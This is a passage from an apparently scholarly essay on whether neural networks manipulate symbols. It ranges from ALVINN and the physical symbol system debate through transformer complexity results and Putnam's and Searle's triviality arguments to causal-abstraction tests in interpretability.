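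The output was a hump of activity somewhere along the row, and the program steered towards the middle of the hump. Suppose units 14, 15 and 16 had activations of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6, and the others had activations of zero. The average position, weighted by activation, is (14 × 0.4 + 15 × 1.0 + 16 × 0.6) / 2.0 = 15.1, so the vehicle would steer a tenth of the way from direction 15 to direction 16.

ALVINN's input is a set of pixel brightness values whose sizes matter, as in the image models discussed earlier, and its output is a position on a scale. Neither consists of symbols in the narrower sense, so the boundary claim is false of ALVINN. The hardware claim is true of it, as it is of any network run on a digital computer.

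Vera and Simon say in a footnote that they believe the network is symbolic "but will not undertake a discussion of this issue here". The network may not meet even their own conditions. It never classifies two patterns as alike or different, since a slightly different picture produces slightly different steering. They also say that a physical symbol system stores and modifies symbol structures in a memory. The trained network has no such memory, because it processes each picture separately. Brooks's robots have a similar problem, because by Vera and Simon's own account the robots don't keep information after using it for an action.

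The engineers who worked on Navlab used "symbolic" differently. In a passage that Vera and Simon quote, Pomerleau and two colleagues write that the networks were good at following roads and avoiding obstacles but had "limited capability for the symbolic tasks" that a journey required. The networks couldn't, for example, decide to turn left to reach a destination. Navlab had a map and a planning program for such decisions, and another component took control from the network whenever the vehicle had to choose a route. The engineers used "symbolic" for what the map and planner had and the network lacked. If the network is symbolic too, we need another word for that distinction.

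### Objections to so wide a definition

In *Situated Action*, a response in the same issue of the journal, Clancey (1993) argues that Vera and Simon's use of "symbol system" lumps together "vending machines, conventional expert systems, situated automata", cats and people. (Expert systems are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and situated automata are robots somewhat like Brooks's.) A vending machine does seem to qualify. It can tell one coin from another and act accordingly, and pressing a button gives it access to a particular bar of chocolate. But a robot designer learns almost nothing about how to build a machine from knowing that it belongs to the same category as a vending machine. Clancey adds that Navlab's network was clearly not the kind of mechanism that Newell and Simon described in their 1972 book on human problem solving.

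Clancey accepts that symbolic models can describe behaviour well, or even control a useful robot, but argues that because "we can model anything symbolically", a model's success is poor evidence that the thing it describes works in the same way. Clancey also distinguishes representations that an agent reads and interprets, such as a recipe, from those that only an outside observer finds in the agent. For example, a biologist can read a stretch of DNA as a code, but the animal that carries it doesn't. Similarly, when we describe one of ALVINN's middle units as a sign that the road bends left, we are interpreting the unit as outside observers.

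A claim can be very general without being empty. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the claim that all living things consist of cells, which covers both yeast and elephants. But a biologist can describe what something without cells would look like, and could in principle find a living example. Vera and Simon write that nobody has described a system capable of intelligent action that lacks even rudimentary representations. If a wired-in reflex counts as a representation, it is hard to imagine what such a system could be.

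Agre objected that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right", according to *Symbols and Situations*, a LibreTexts online textbook chapter on the dispute. The chapter also describes two ways to tighten the definition. Pylyshyn holds that designation alone isn't enough, because a system can keep track of an object without representing anything about it, just as you can point at something without saying what it is. Andrew Wells argued in 1996 that a physical symbol system must be a universal machine, able to imitate any Turing machine, and that Brooks's robots are not universal machines.

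Wells is right about what Newell and Simon originally meant, and the same objection excludes ALVINN, because a network with no memory and a fixed number of steps can't run an arbitrary program. But universality is a poor test of whether something works with symbols, since the stroke-adding machine would fail it too.

Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, objected specifically to Vera and Simon's treatment of ALVINN. They write that Vera and Simon stretched the hypothesis too far by forcing ALVINN into "their already bulging symbolist tent". The objection depends on the difference between symbols and signals. A signal is any quantity that carries information, such as the voltage from a microphone, and a computer can store it as digits. If we count all signals as symbols, both halves of Newell and Simon's hypothesis become almost impossible to deny.

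One half of the physical symbol system hypothesis is that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. These systems are universal, so they can imitate anything a digital machine can do, including intelligent behaviour if that behaviour can be digitised. Touretzky and Pomerleau joke that only a dualist "or some other sort of mystic" would disagree. The other half is that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence. Every intelligent animal has nerves that carry signals, so if signals count as symbols, this half is also true, whatever the nerves do with them.

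The remaining claim is that intelligence can be digitised. I would not call it completely empty, since Searle and others have denied that running a program is enough for understanding. But it doesn't help us choose between a neural network and a LISP program as a theory of the mind, because both are digital when they run on a computer. Newell and Simon's hypothesis was meant to help with that choice.

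In *The Hearts of Symbols*, Touretzky (1993) requires a symbol to be more than a signal, defining symbols as "the things whose composition produces systematic, combinatorial representations". Touretzky applies this definition to a network by Terry Regier that learned to detect when one object in a simple cartoon was above another or moving into it. However well the detectors worked, Touretzky found no symbols in the model, because it had no way to combine "above" with anything else. ALVINN doesn't meet the definition either, because its middle layer might register that the road bends left but couldn't combine that with "after the bridge" or "unless the light is red".

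On this view, symbols don't have to be arbitrary marks. Touretzky mentions a network by Jeffrey Elman in which the pattern for a word varied with its context, and is willing to call a cluster of such patterns a symbol. Earlier, Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, suggested that further progress with networks might require rebuilding the symbolic level out of new materials rather than rejecting it.

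Vera and Simon's best defence is that they require symbols to designate something, so they don't count every signal as a symbol. They also think the choice of vocabulary depends partly on timescale. For events that last several hundred milliseconds, they think it almost essential to describe thinking as rules operating on symbols, but for events of a few milliseconds one might prefer to talk about neurons. This is sensible, but it makes "symbolic" a label for a level of description, so we have to ask how well the description works at that level. For ALVINN, the rule "if the road bends left, steer left" leaves out how far to turn the wheel, which is most of what the network learned.

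*Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (Rosenbloom, 2023) concludes that work with neural networks has weakened the hypothesis, but that nothing satisfactory has replaced it. It proposes a new account of symbols, as atoms or placeholders, that is meant to cover both symbolic and neural systems.

### The Turing tarpit

The computer scientist Alan Perlis warned programmers in 1982 of the "Turing tar-pit", where "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy". He meant programming languages that can express any program but are so basic that writing one is painful. Derthick and Plaut (1986), in *Is Distributed Connectionism Compatible with the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis?*, use the phrase for a trap in arguments about the mind. All universal machines can imitate one another, so showing that a design is universal doesn't distinguish it from any other universal design.

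A LISP program can simulate a neural network, and a suitable network with fractional weights can simulate a Turing machine running LISP. Networks and symbol systems can therefore compute the same functions, given unlimited time and memory, but this doesn't make them equivalent in other respects.

The differences show up in the number of steps a task takes. Suppose a machine has to check whether a string of 1,000 letters reads the same backwards. A Turing machine with one tape can compare the first letter with the last, then the second with the second-last, and so on. Moving back and forth along the tape for each comparison takes about 500,000 steps in total. A machine with two tapes can copy the string onto the second tape, return to the start of one copy, and compare the two in opposite directions, which takes about 3,000 steps. The two machines compute the same function, and each can simulate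 the other, but an engineer or a psychologist would care a great deal about which one they had.

The Church–Turing thesis implies that all ways of representing things with symbols are equivalent, but Touretzky calls this equivalence irrelevant to cognitive science because it ignores what neurons can do, how much memory is available and how quickly an animal has to respond. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and people can recognise a face in about half a second, so the brain has time for only a hundred or so steps in a row. A theory of how people recognise faces that needs 500,000 steps in a row is therefore wrong, even if those steps would produce the right answer.

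The hardware claim about neural networks is also too broad to be informative, because it is equally true of a chess program or a weather simulation.

### Kautz's classification

The same problem appears in Henry Kautz's classification of neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbols in some way. Kautz proposed six arrangements in a 2020 lecture, *The Third AI Summer*.

| Arrangement | Example |
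|---|---|
| Symbols in, neural processing, symbols out | A network that translates text |
| A symbolic program that calls a neural network | AlphaGo, a Go program whose search uses networks to judge positions |
| A network that turns raw input into symbols for a symbolic program | A system that lists the objects in a picture, then reasons about the list |
| A network trained on the results of symbolic rules | A network that learns to integrate formulas from solved examples |
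| A network with symbolic rules built into its structure | A network that represents logical statements as operations on vectors |
| A network with a symbolic reasoning engine inside it | Mostly a hope for the future in 2020 |

The first arrangement includes ordinary deep learning on text. Language models, the family-tree network and the "thought vector" translation programs mentioned earlier all belong to it, so the category doesn't distinguish between systems that work very differently inside.

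In their survey *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave*, Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb identify this class with standard deep learning and acknowledge that some people would find it a stretch to call it neuro-symbolic. They include it to make the point that a network's inputs and outputs can be symbols. Md Kamruzzaman Sarker and colleagues, in a 2021 survey, likewise describe it as a common approach in which all the processing is neural. If this class counts as neuro-symbolic AI, then so does the work of nearly everyone who works on language models, though most of them wouldn't describe it that way.

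Still, Kautz's first class is narrower than Vera and Simon's category, since it leaves out both ALVINN and Brooks's robots. The boundary claim therefore distinguishes some neural networks from others, but the objection is that it gives little information about the ones it includes.

### What a transformer can decide

The best reply to this complaint is mathematical. If we treat a language model as a device that takes in strings, we can ask exactly which problems about strings it can solve, and the answer depends on how the network is built.

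Nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer, a step called attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted average of vectors from other positions, usually only earlier ones. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied which yes-or-no questions such a network can answer immediately after reading its input. They assumed that the number of layers stays fixed however long the input is, and that the number of bits used to store each number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million tokens, that means a small multiple of 20 bits, enough to write down the position of any token.

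They proved that a family of simple circuits can do anything that such a transformer can do. The circuits consist of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input, and the depth (the number of gates that a signal passes through from input to output) stays the same. Complexity theorists use the name TC0 for the set of problems that these circuits can solve. The proof works because each layer of the transformer multiplies, adds and divides numbers, and threshold circuits of fixed depth can do all of these. A transformer with a fixed number of layers therefore needs only a circuit of fixed depth.

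A single simple program can produce the circuit for every input length, so the design contains no hidden answers, unlike Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, whose exact real weights could encode them.

TC0 includes addition, multiplication and sorting, but it probably leaves out some problems that seem much easier. In one of them, five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. The input is a list of swaps, such as 1–3, 3–5, 2–5, 1–4, and the question is whether the ball ends up in position 2. In this example, the ball moves from position 1 to 3, then to 5, then to 2, and the last swap doesn't affect it, so the answer is yes. A machine with five states, one for each position, can solve this problem for a list of any length.

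In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that problems of this kind are as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Theorists generally expect NC1 to be larger than TC0, but nobody had proved it when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote their paper. If it is larger, no transformer of the kind they studied can track the ball through every possible list of swaps and answer immediately. The task is difficult because each swap depends on the result of the one before, while a transformer has only a fixed number of layers for sequential steps.

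The theorem applies to inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out a large model that handles every list of up to fifty swaps. It also concerns what some choice of weights could achieve, and training may not find those weights.

### What intermediate tokens add

The limit no longer applies if the model can write before it answers. In the example with the cups, it can write the ball's position after each swap: 3, 5, 2, 2. To produce each token, it only has to look up the previous position and the next swap, which takes a few layers at most.

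Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). If the number of intermediate tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, including the one that follows the ball. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

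The proof that a transformer can solve all of them shows how it could imitate a Turing machine. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. It never writes out the whole tape, so it has to work out what is on the current square from these tokens. For example, the machine that adds a stroke to a row of three moves right three times, writes a stroke on the blank square and moves left. If each move right counts as +1 and each move left as −1, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the machine is now two squares to the right of where it started. The transformer uses attention to find the last step the machine took on that square, which was its third, and the token for that step records a stroke. The transformer now has the state and the scanned symbol, so it can look up the next rule.

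The proof in the other direction is simpler. A Turing machine can compute each of the transformer's tokens in polynomial time, and there are only polynomially many tokens, so it can simulate the whole run in polynomial time.

These results depend on some idealisations. The length of each number is again proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Attention divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest, whereas real attention gives every position some weight. The construction also needs a slightly more general version of normalisation, the step that rescales vectors to a standard size between layers. None of these idealisations seems far-fetched, but a real model only approximates the machine in the theorem.

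More recent results separate the effect of writing symbols from the effect of having more room to calculate. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers that receive extra blank tokens before they answer. With polynomially many of these, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC0 (in its uniform version, where one simple program produces all the circuits). TC0 is also the limit for transformers that answer immediately, so blank tokens let a transformer reach that limit but not exceed it. This fits the earlier experiments in which meaningless dots helped mainly with problems that split into independent parts. If TC0 is smaller than P, as theorists expect, the content of the intermediate tokens affects which problems a transformer can solve.

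A transformer can also get past the limit without writing any symbols, if it uses more layers for longer inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, another paper by Merrill and Sabharwal from 2025, studies transformers that run some of the same layers repeatedly, so that the number of layers grows as the logarithm of the input's length. Such a transformer can follow the ball by combining the swaps in pairs, with each pair becoming a single rearrangement of the cups, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Four swaps take two rounds, and a million take about twenty. In the paper's experiments, the number of layers that transformers needed to learn such tasks closely matched the theory.

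Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved a different kind of result in *Constant Bit-Size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, also from 2025. They showed that a transformer of fixed size, with a fixed number of bits in each of its numbers, can imitate any Turing machine if it can write for as long as it needs and has a long enough context window (the stretch of recent text that it can see). On its own, that result would not distinguish transformers from the many other systems that can imitate any Turing machine. But they also proved that the length of the window plays the same role as the amount of tape, so a transformer that can see a certain number of tokens can solve the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about that much memory.

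A critic such as Touretzky could fairly reply that none of these theorems follows from the phrase "symbols in, symbols out" alone. The limits come from the number of layers, the precision of the numbers and the length of the window, which are resources that arguments from universality leave out. The string-to-string view provides a precise question that one can ask of very different designs. Asking it can show, for example, that a transformer needs either written steps or more layers to follow a ball under five cups. That isn't true of computers in general, and it doesn't follow from the hardware claim.

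## Whether the definition of computation can exclude any physical object

Clancey complained that Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol system covers vending machines as well as people. Some philosophers go further and argue that the usual definition of computation covers every physical object, including rocks and walls. If they are right, a neural network manipulates symbols only in the sense that any other object does.

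Their arguments are about what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. On the simplest account, a system implements a computation if we can pair the system's physical states with the computation's states so that both go through matching sequences.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known argument in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the proof and goes through it in detail. The proof is about finite automata without inputs, which have a finite list of states and a rule that fixes which state follows each one. For example, if A always leads to B and B always leads to A, the automaton runs A, B, A, B.

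Putnam argues that every ordinary object implements every automaton without inputs. He assumes that such an object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing light and gravity from its surroundings always affect it slightly. We can therefore call whatever a rock goes through in one minute state 1, whatever it goes through in the next minute state 2, and so on up to state 4. If we count "1 or 3" as A and "2 or 4" as B, the rock runs A, B, A, B over the four minutes. For an automaton that runs A, B, C, B, we would count 1 as A, "2 or 4" as B and 3 as C. The same method works for any automaton without inputs and any length of time.

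A 1 in a computer's memory is a group of different physical states, since many arrangements of electrons give a voltage in the right range. "1 or 3" is also a group of states, so that alone doesn't stop it from being a real physical state. Chalmers doesn't reject it as an unnatural grouping, because he sees no objective difference between natural and unnatural groupings that could exclude it.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements should have the same structure as WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s. Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation might exclude walls. The deeper problem, he thought, was that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", as he wrote in The New York Review of Books. Physics describes masses and charges, but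 somebody has to decide that a certain voltage counts as a 1.

He is right that somebody has to choose. But once engineers have decided that a high voltage is a 1, the circuit's physical behaviour determines whether it adds correctly. Similarly, we can choose to measure a mountain in feet or metres, but that choice doesn't make its height a matter of opinion. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) defends a similar view, arguing that even if everything computes something under some description, the claim that a system runs a particular program can be far from trivial once the context fixes how we describe the system. This helps only if we can rule out some descriptions, though, because Putnam's description of the rock already includes the automaton's whole run.

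### Systems with the same inputs and outputs

Putnam accepted that his result doesn't extend to automata with inputs and outputs. We can't pair inputs and outputs with physical events however we like, and a rock has no keyboard or screen. But he argued that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour.

Chalmers gives an example of how much this would include. One machine prints 0 whatever number it receives. Another works out whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. Their outputs are identical, and if Putnam is right, the first machine also implements the second machine's program.

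Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on a system's internal organisation and not on what it is made of. If any system with the right behaviour automatically has the right organisation, functionalism becomes behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just a matter of behaving in certain ways.

Putnam's claim is just as damaging to an account that defines computation by its input and output strings. Suppose that one chatbot works out its answers, another looks them up in an impossibly large table, and they always give the same answers. If Putnam is right, both chatbots implement every program that gives those answers, and there are no further facts about how either computes. The boundary claim would still hold, because the tokens are fixed. But the representation claim would be true of any network whose outputs match those of some symbolic program,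 whatever its vectors were like.

### Transitions that did not happen

Chalmers replies that the rock has matched one run of the automaton, which is not the same as implementing it. "A leads to B" means the system would go from A to B whenever it was in A. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the rock might have entered a state that was neither 2 nor 4. An automaton may also have states that don't come up in a particular run. If C leads to D in its table, the rock needs a state that counts as C and would lead to one that counts as D.

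Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), objects that if we fix the time period and the inputs, the rock still goes through the same series of states as the automaton. That is true, but a film of someone doing long division also goes through the same steps as the person, and we wouldn't normally say that the film divides. Bishop was mainly concerned with consciousness, where it is harder to see why things that never happened should matter.

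Chalmers then shows that his own requirements are easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a watch, which reliably goes through states 1, 2, 3 and 4 whatever the weather, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. We label the watch's states A, B, A, B when the dial is at its first setting, and C, D and whatever follows D when the dial is at its second. The rock now has states for the whole table, and each would lead to the right successor. A rock with a watch and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs (if we let the watch run forever, so that there is always a next state). Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since they can only follow a fixed track.

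Inputs make the test harder to pass, because the next state has to depend on them and a watch ticks the same way whatever the input. But a system can pass if it keeps a record of every input. Suppose the machine that always prints 0 also stores each number it receives. We could then label the state "has received 7" with whatever state the prime-testing program would be in after receiving 7. The machine would go through the right states for any series of inputs, including ones it never received, even though it never tests whether a number is prime. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but accepts it for automata whose states have no parts, so Putnam was nearly right about those automata.

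Chalmers's solution is to require that states have parts. In his combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of values, like the symbols on the squares of a tape. Each part of the list must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of values.

Suppose an automaton has two parts, each 0 or 1, that swap values at every step. 01 becomes 10 and 10 becomes 01, while 00 and 11 stay the same. If we use the left and right halves of the rock as the two parts, we can easily label its history so that it reads 01, 10, 01, 10. But to implement the automaton, the left half's next state would have to depend on the right half's present state. If both halves had been in states labelled 1, both would have had to stay in states labelled 1. Nothing in the rock makes its halves copy each other, so it doesn't implement the automaton, though a circuit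 that swaps two bits does. WordStar has vastly more parts, and there is no chance that Searle's wall has all the required connections between them.

A system could get round this requirement by keeping records, but only in theory. Every part would need to record the previous states of all the others, so a system with three parts would triple in size at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. Chalmers thinks such a system shouldn't count as an implementation, but his definition allows it, and he left finding the missing condition to future work.

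The philosopher Shagrir points out that a system that passes the test may also pass it for several complicated automata at once. This can happen on a small scale in a gate with three voltage levels. Suppose its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count medium and high as 1, the gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. If we count only high as 1, it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. Chalmers is not worried by such cases, because one computer can run many programs. His account would be empty only if every system implemented everything. This gate does not, since no way of grouping the voltages makes it output 1 only when its inputs differ.

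Chalmers acknowledges that the requirement of separate regions may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves data around, so one variable can be in different places at different times. Neural networks are a harder case, because the patterns for an elephant and a dog can use the same units. But some condition of this kind is needed, because Chalmers shows that an automaton with parts is otherwise as easy to implement as one without them.

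### Labels, functions and interpretations

*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists twelve philosophers who have responded to arguments like Putnam's. They generally accept that unrestricted pairing makes implementation trivial, and they add restrictions to try to save the idea that the mind computes.

Jack Copeland proposed in 1996 that nobody may make up the labels after the event. Putnam breaks this rule, because he has to know how the rock and the automaton both behaved before he can label states 1 and 3 as A. The forum note *caio petroncini's shortform* contrasts this with a processor, where a voltage above a fixed threshold is a 1 whatever program runs later.

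The rule excludes the plain rock, but not the rock with a watch in it. We know in advance that the watch will show 12:01, 12:02, 12:03 and 12:04, so we can write down the labels A, B, A, B before it starts. The problem is that whoever writes the labels has to work out the automaton's run first. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, makes this point using whole numbers. If pairing steps were enough, the list 1, 2, 3, 4 would implement the first four steps of any program, but the pairing would only be a list of those steps. The extra digit that "solved" the halting problem was similar, because somebody had put the answer there beforehand. Copeland, like Chalmers, also required the labels to give the right results in circumstances that didn't occur.

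Gualtiero Piccinini starts from what a system is for. On his account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process its inputs by a rule, where the rule depends only on differences between parts of the inputs and not on what they are made of. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, discusses these elements under the headings of rules, medium-independence and teleological functions. ("Teleological" means to do with purposes, as when we say that a heart is for pumping blood.)

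On Piccinini's account, a rock on a hillside doesn't compute because it isn't for anything. A rock on a desk may be for holding down paper, but this depends on its weight, so it doesn't compute either. The account also allows for mistakes. A calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 has malfunctioned, whereas by Putnam's method we could find an automaton that the broken calculator implements perfectly.

The drawback is that we now need an account of purposes, which may not be precise enough for neural networks. A language model's purpose is to produce text, and its training rewards it for predicting tokens, but neither fact determines which algorithm it uses. Piccinini's account therefore gives us a good reason to say that the model computes and the rock doesn't, but it is much less help in assessing the representation claim.

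Harnad's distinction between trivial and nontrivial computation depends on how many ways the symbols can be interpreted. In a trivial system, we can swap the symbols' meanings freely and everything still makes sense. The rock's A, B, A, B could stand for day and night, on and off, or either pair reversed. Nontrivial systems have few such alternatives, if any. Harnad mentions "and" and "or" in elementary logic as one of the special cases in which a swap works. If we exchange true and false throughout the table for "and", we get the table for "or".

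This is a good reason to call the rock's alternation trivial, but it doesn't help with the wall. If we label the wall's states by copying out a run of WordStar, the labels will have as rich an interpretation as WordStar itself. Harnad's condition picks out the interesting strings of symbols, but we still need a restriction like Chalmers's or Copeland's to determine when a physical object really contains them.

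Mark Sprevak's 2018 review covers arguments by Putnam, Searle, Chalmers and Ian Hinckfuss, who imagined a bucket of water in the sun whose internal activity briefly matches that of a human mind. Sprevak concludes that such arguments refute the simple pairing account. More demanding accounts can exclude the rock and the bucket, but each has a drawback. For example, if we require computation to involve symbols that already have meaning, we can't use computation to explain where meaning comes from. Sprevak tentatively recommends a pluralist theory that tries to limit the drawbacks, but it remains unsettled which drawback is worth accepting.

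### Matching neural networks to algorithms

Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage over Putnam because they can set any unit to any value and run the network again. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose defining implementation by such experiments. Under their definition, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's states has the same effects as making the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables, a relation called causal abstraction.

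Their example is an algorithm that takes four bits. It checks whether the first two are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and answers yes if both checks give the same result. A small network can do the same with numbers. One unit subtracts the second input from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with 0. Both units output 0 exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so together they can serve as the first check.

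To test this, we run the network on 0, 0, 1, 1. The numbers in each pair are equal, so it outputs yes. Then we run it on 1, 0, 1, 1, where the two units have the values 1 and 0, and copy these values into the first run. In the algorithm, the first check now fails and the second succeeds, so the output should change to no. The network passes if its output matches the algorithm's after this swap and every other swap of this kind.

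The test includes situations that never arise in normal use, as Chalmers wanted. In this example each variable has its own units, but in larger networks variables usually don't. Researchers therefore first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's vector into a new list of numbers, and then swap entries in that list. Most have used linear maps, such as rotations, because they assumed that networks represent things along straight lines in the space of vectors.

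*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be as complicated as we like, the test excludes almost nothing. A network then counts as implementing any algorithm for a given task, as long as five assumptions hold. The network must solve the task. It must be possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is for strings. No layer may lose information about the input. Every layer must have states that lead to each possible answer. The network must also be wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order.

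Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though not always true. They prove that the second holds for untrained transformers, treating weights and activations as exact real numbers. They also note that some models have tokens that no internal state can produce.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a layer has two units, and the network outputs yes if the first is below 0.5. One input gives the vector (0.2, 0.1) and another gives (0.7, 0.4). We choose a map that turns the first vector into (1, 1) and the second into (2, 2), so that either number alone identifies the input. We then replace the first entry of (1, 1) with the first entry of (2, 2), which gives (2, 1). No input produces this list, so we can choose which vector it stands for. If the algorithm outputs no after this swap, we choose (0.8, 0.3). If it outputs yes, we choose (0.3, 0.8). We can do the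 same for every other swap, because there are always enough unused vectors that lead to the output we need.

This resembles Putnam's labelling of the rock, because whoever builds the map works out what the algorithm would do, then labels the network's states to fit. It also supports his claim about systems with the same inputs and outputs, in a form that applies directly to neural networks.

### Experiments with untrained networks

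The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps on real networks, using a small reversible neural network as the complicated map. They scored each map by how often the network gave the algorithm's answer after a swap.

One task was the check on two pairs described above, with each bit replaced by four numbers. In a trained network, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would suggest that the algorithm's variables are harder to find there. With the complicated map, the difference between layers disappeared. An untrained network with random weights scored over 80 per cent with the most complicated map, while guessing would give about 50.

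The other main task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. A typical prompt said that two friends, Juana and Kristi, had found a mango, and ended with "Kristi gave it to". The right answer was "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Untrained models of all four sizes scored 100 per cent, even though they produce nonsense without a swap. Every scored run included a swap, so the map could steer the model towards an answer it couldn't produce without one. With linear maps, the largest model came close to a perfect score only after full training.

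A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to decide whether "P and Q, or Q and R" is true, where each letter means that two items are equal. One algorithm works out "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately. Another works out "P or R" and combines it with Q. Both always give the same answer, so they are a good test of whether implementing an algorithm is only a matter of behaviour. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm in its second layer and another to use the second algorithm. Linear maps gave perfect scores for the algorithm each network had learned, and about 75 and 65 per cent for the other. With the complicated map, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks.

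So the linear maps could detect a real difference between the networks. I think this is the best evidence against Putnam's claim about systems with the same behaviour, since the two algorithms always give the same answers but have different effects inside the network. But it also means the result of such a test depends on the map as well as the network.

On the first task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first item and does everything else in a single step. The theorem implies that some map matches this algorithm to the trained network, but even the complicated maps they trained scored only about 50 per cent. A map trained on 1,000 examples instead of 1.28 million scored over 99 per cent on those examples, probably by memorising them.

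The Pythia result also depended on familiar names. When tested on names that were not in its training data, the map failed on the untrained model but still scored perfectly on the trained one. Testing the map on new names is a practical version of Copeland's rule, because the researchers fix the labels before they see the new cases. It is a better test than a high score alone, and it separates a trained language model from an untrained one even when the map is complicated.

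### Limits on the map

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. A linear map may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and there is growing evidence that networks do store some information that way. With an unrestricted map, researchers will find whatever they are looking for. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case how complicated the map may be.

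Geiger and colleagues also think the central question is which maps to permit, and that it is best approached through generalisation and prediction. If a map is too permissive, we attribute representations to a network that it doesn't have. The definition of a representation in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter, allowing only linear maps that never make a vector longer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm is not enough to locate each variable in the network.

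Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that both "the man" and "the woman" take "is". One number in the model's vector for a subject records gender, with −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and nothing later in the model uses it. A second number is −1 for singular subjects, and the model writes "are" if that number is above 0. The vectors are therefore (−3, −1) for "the man" and (3, −1) for "the woman".

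Now we apply a linear map that replaces the two numbers with their sum and their difference. "The man" becomes (−4, −2) and "the woman" becomes (2, 4). If we swap the woman's sum into the man's list, we get (2, −2), which turns back into the vector (0, 2). The second number is now above 0, so the model writes "are". The map has mixed two numbers that the model keeps separate, so the model wrongly appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are".

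Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such "parasite features" in real models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the swap test is necessary for a network to use a feature, but not sufficient. To rule these cases out, we would need to know when two directions in a network work independently. The researchers call this hard to define, and offer only conditions they believe are usually enough. Chalmers had a similar difficulty in 1996, when he required the parts of a computation to be independent but could not say exactly what that meant without placing them in separate regions.

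## Whether behaviour can show that a network processes symbols

Researchers can change activations inside a neural network and observe the effects, but Griffiths and colleagues point out that such experiments are impractical on people. Most of the argument about whether minds and networks process symbols has therefore relied on behaviour, meaning which problems a system can solve and what mistakes it makes.

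### Lookup tables

Very different systems can behave identically on a finite set of strings. Suppose the task is to reverse a string of two letters, each *a* or *b*. A lookup table can list the four possible strings with their answers. A rule system can copy the letters from last to first. A vector system can represent *a* as 0 and *b* as 1, then multiply the vector (x, y) by a matrix that turns it into (y, x). All three give the same four answers, so we cannot distinguish them by their answers to these strings.

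Testing longer strings helps, because the table has no entry for *abb*. Somebody could add one, but the table would soon become enormous, since there are about a trillion strings of 40 letters. If a system has seen a thousand of these and correctly reverses a thousand others chosen at random, it can't be looking up answers it has seen. It might still be using a larger matrix, though, so the test rules out memorisation but doesn't show that the system follows a rule about symbols.

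In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to criticise the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, only finitely many conversations are possible, and a very large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one side's replies make sense. A machine that stores this list can answer each message by finding a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and typing its next line. Block writes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

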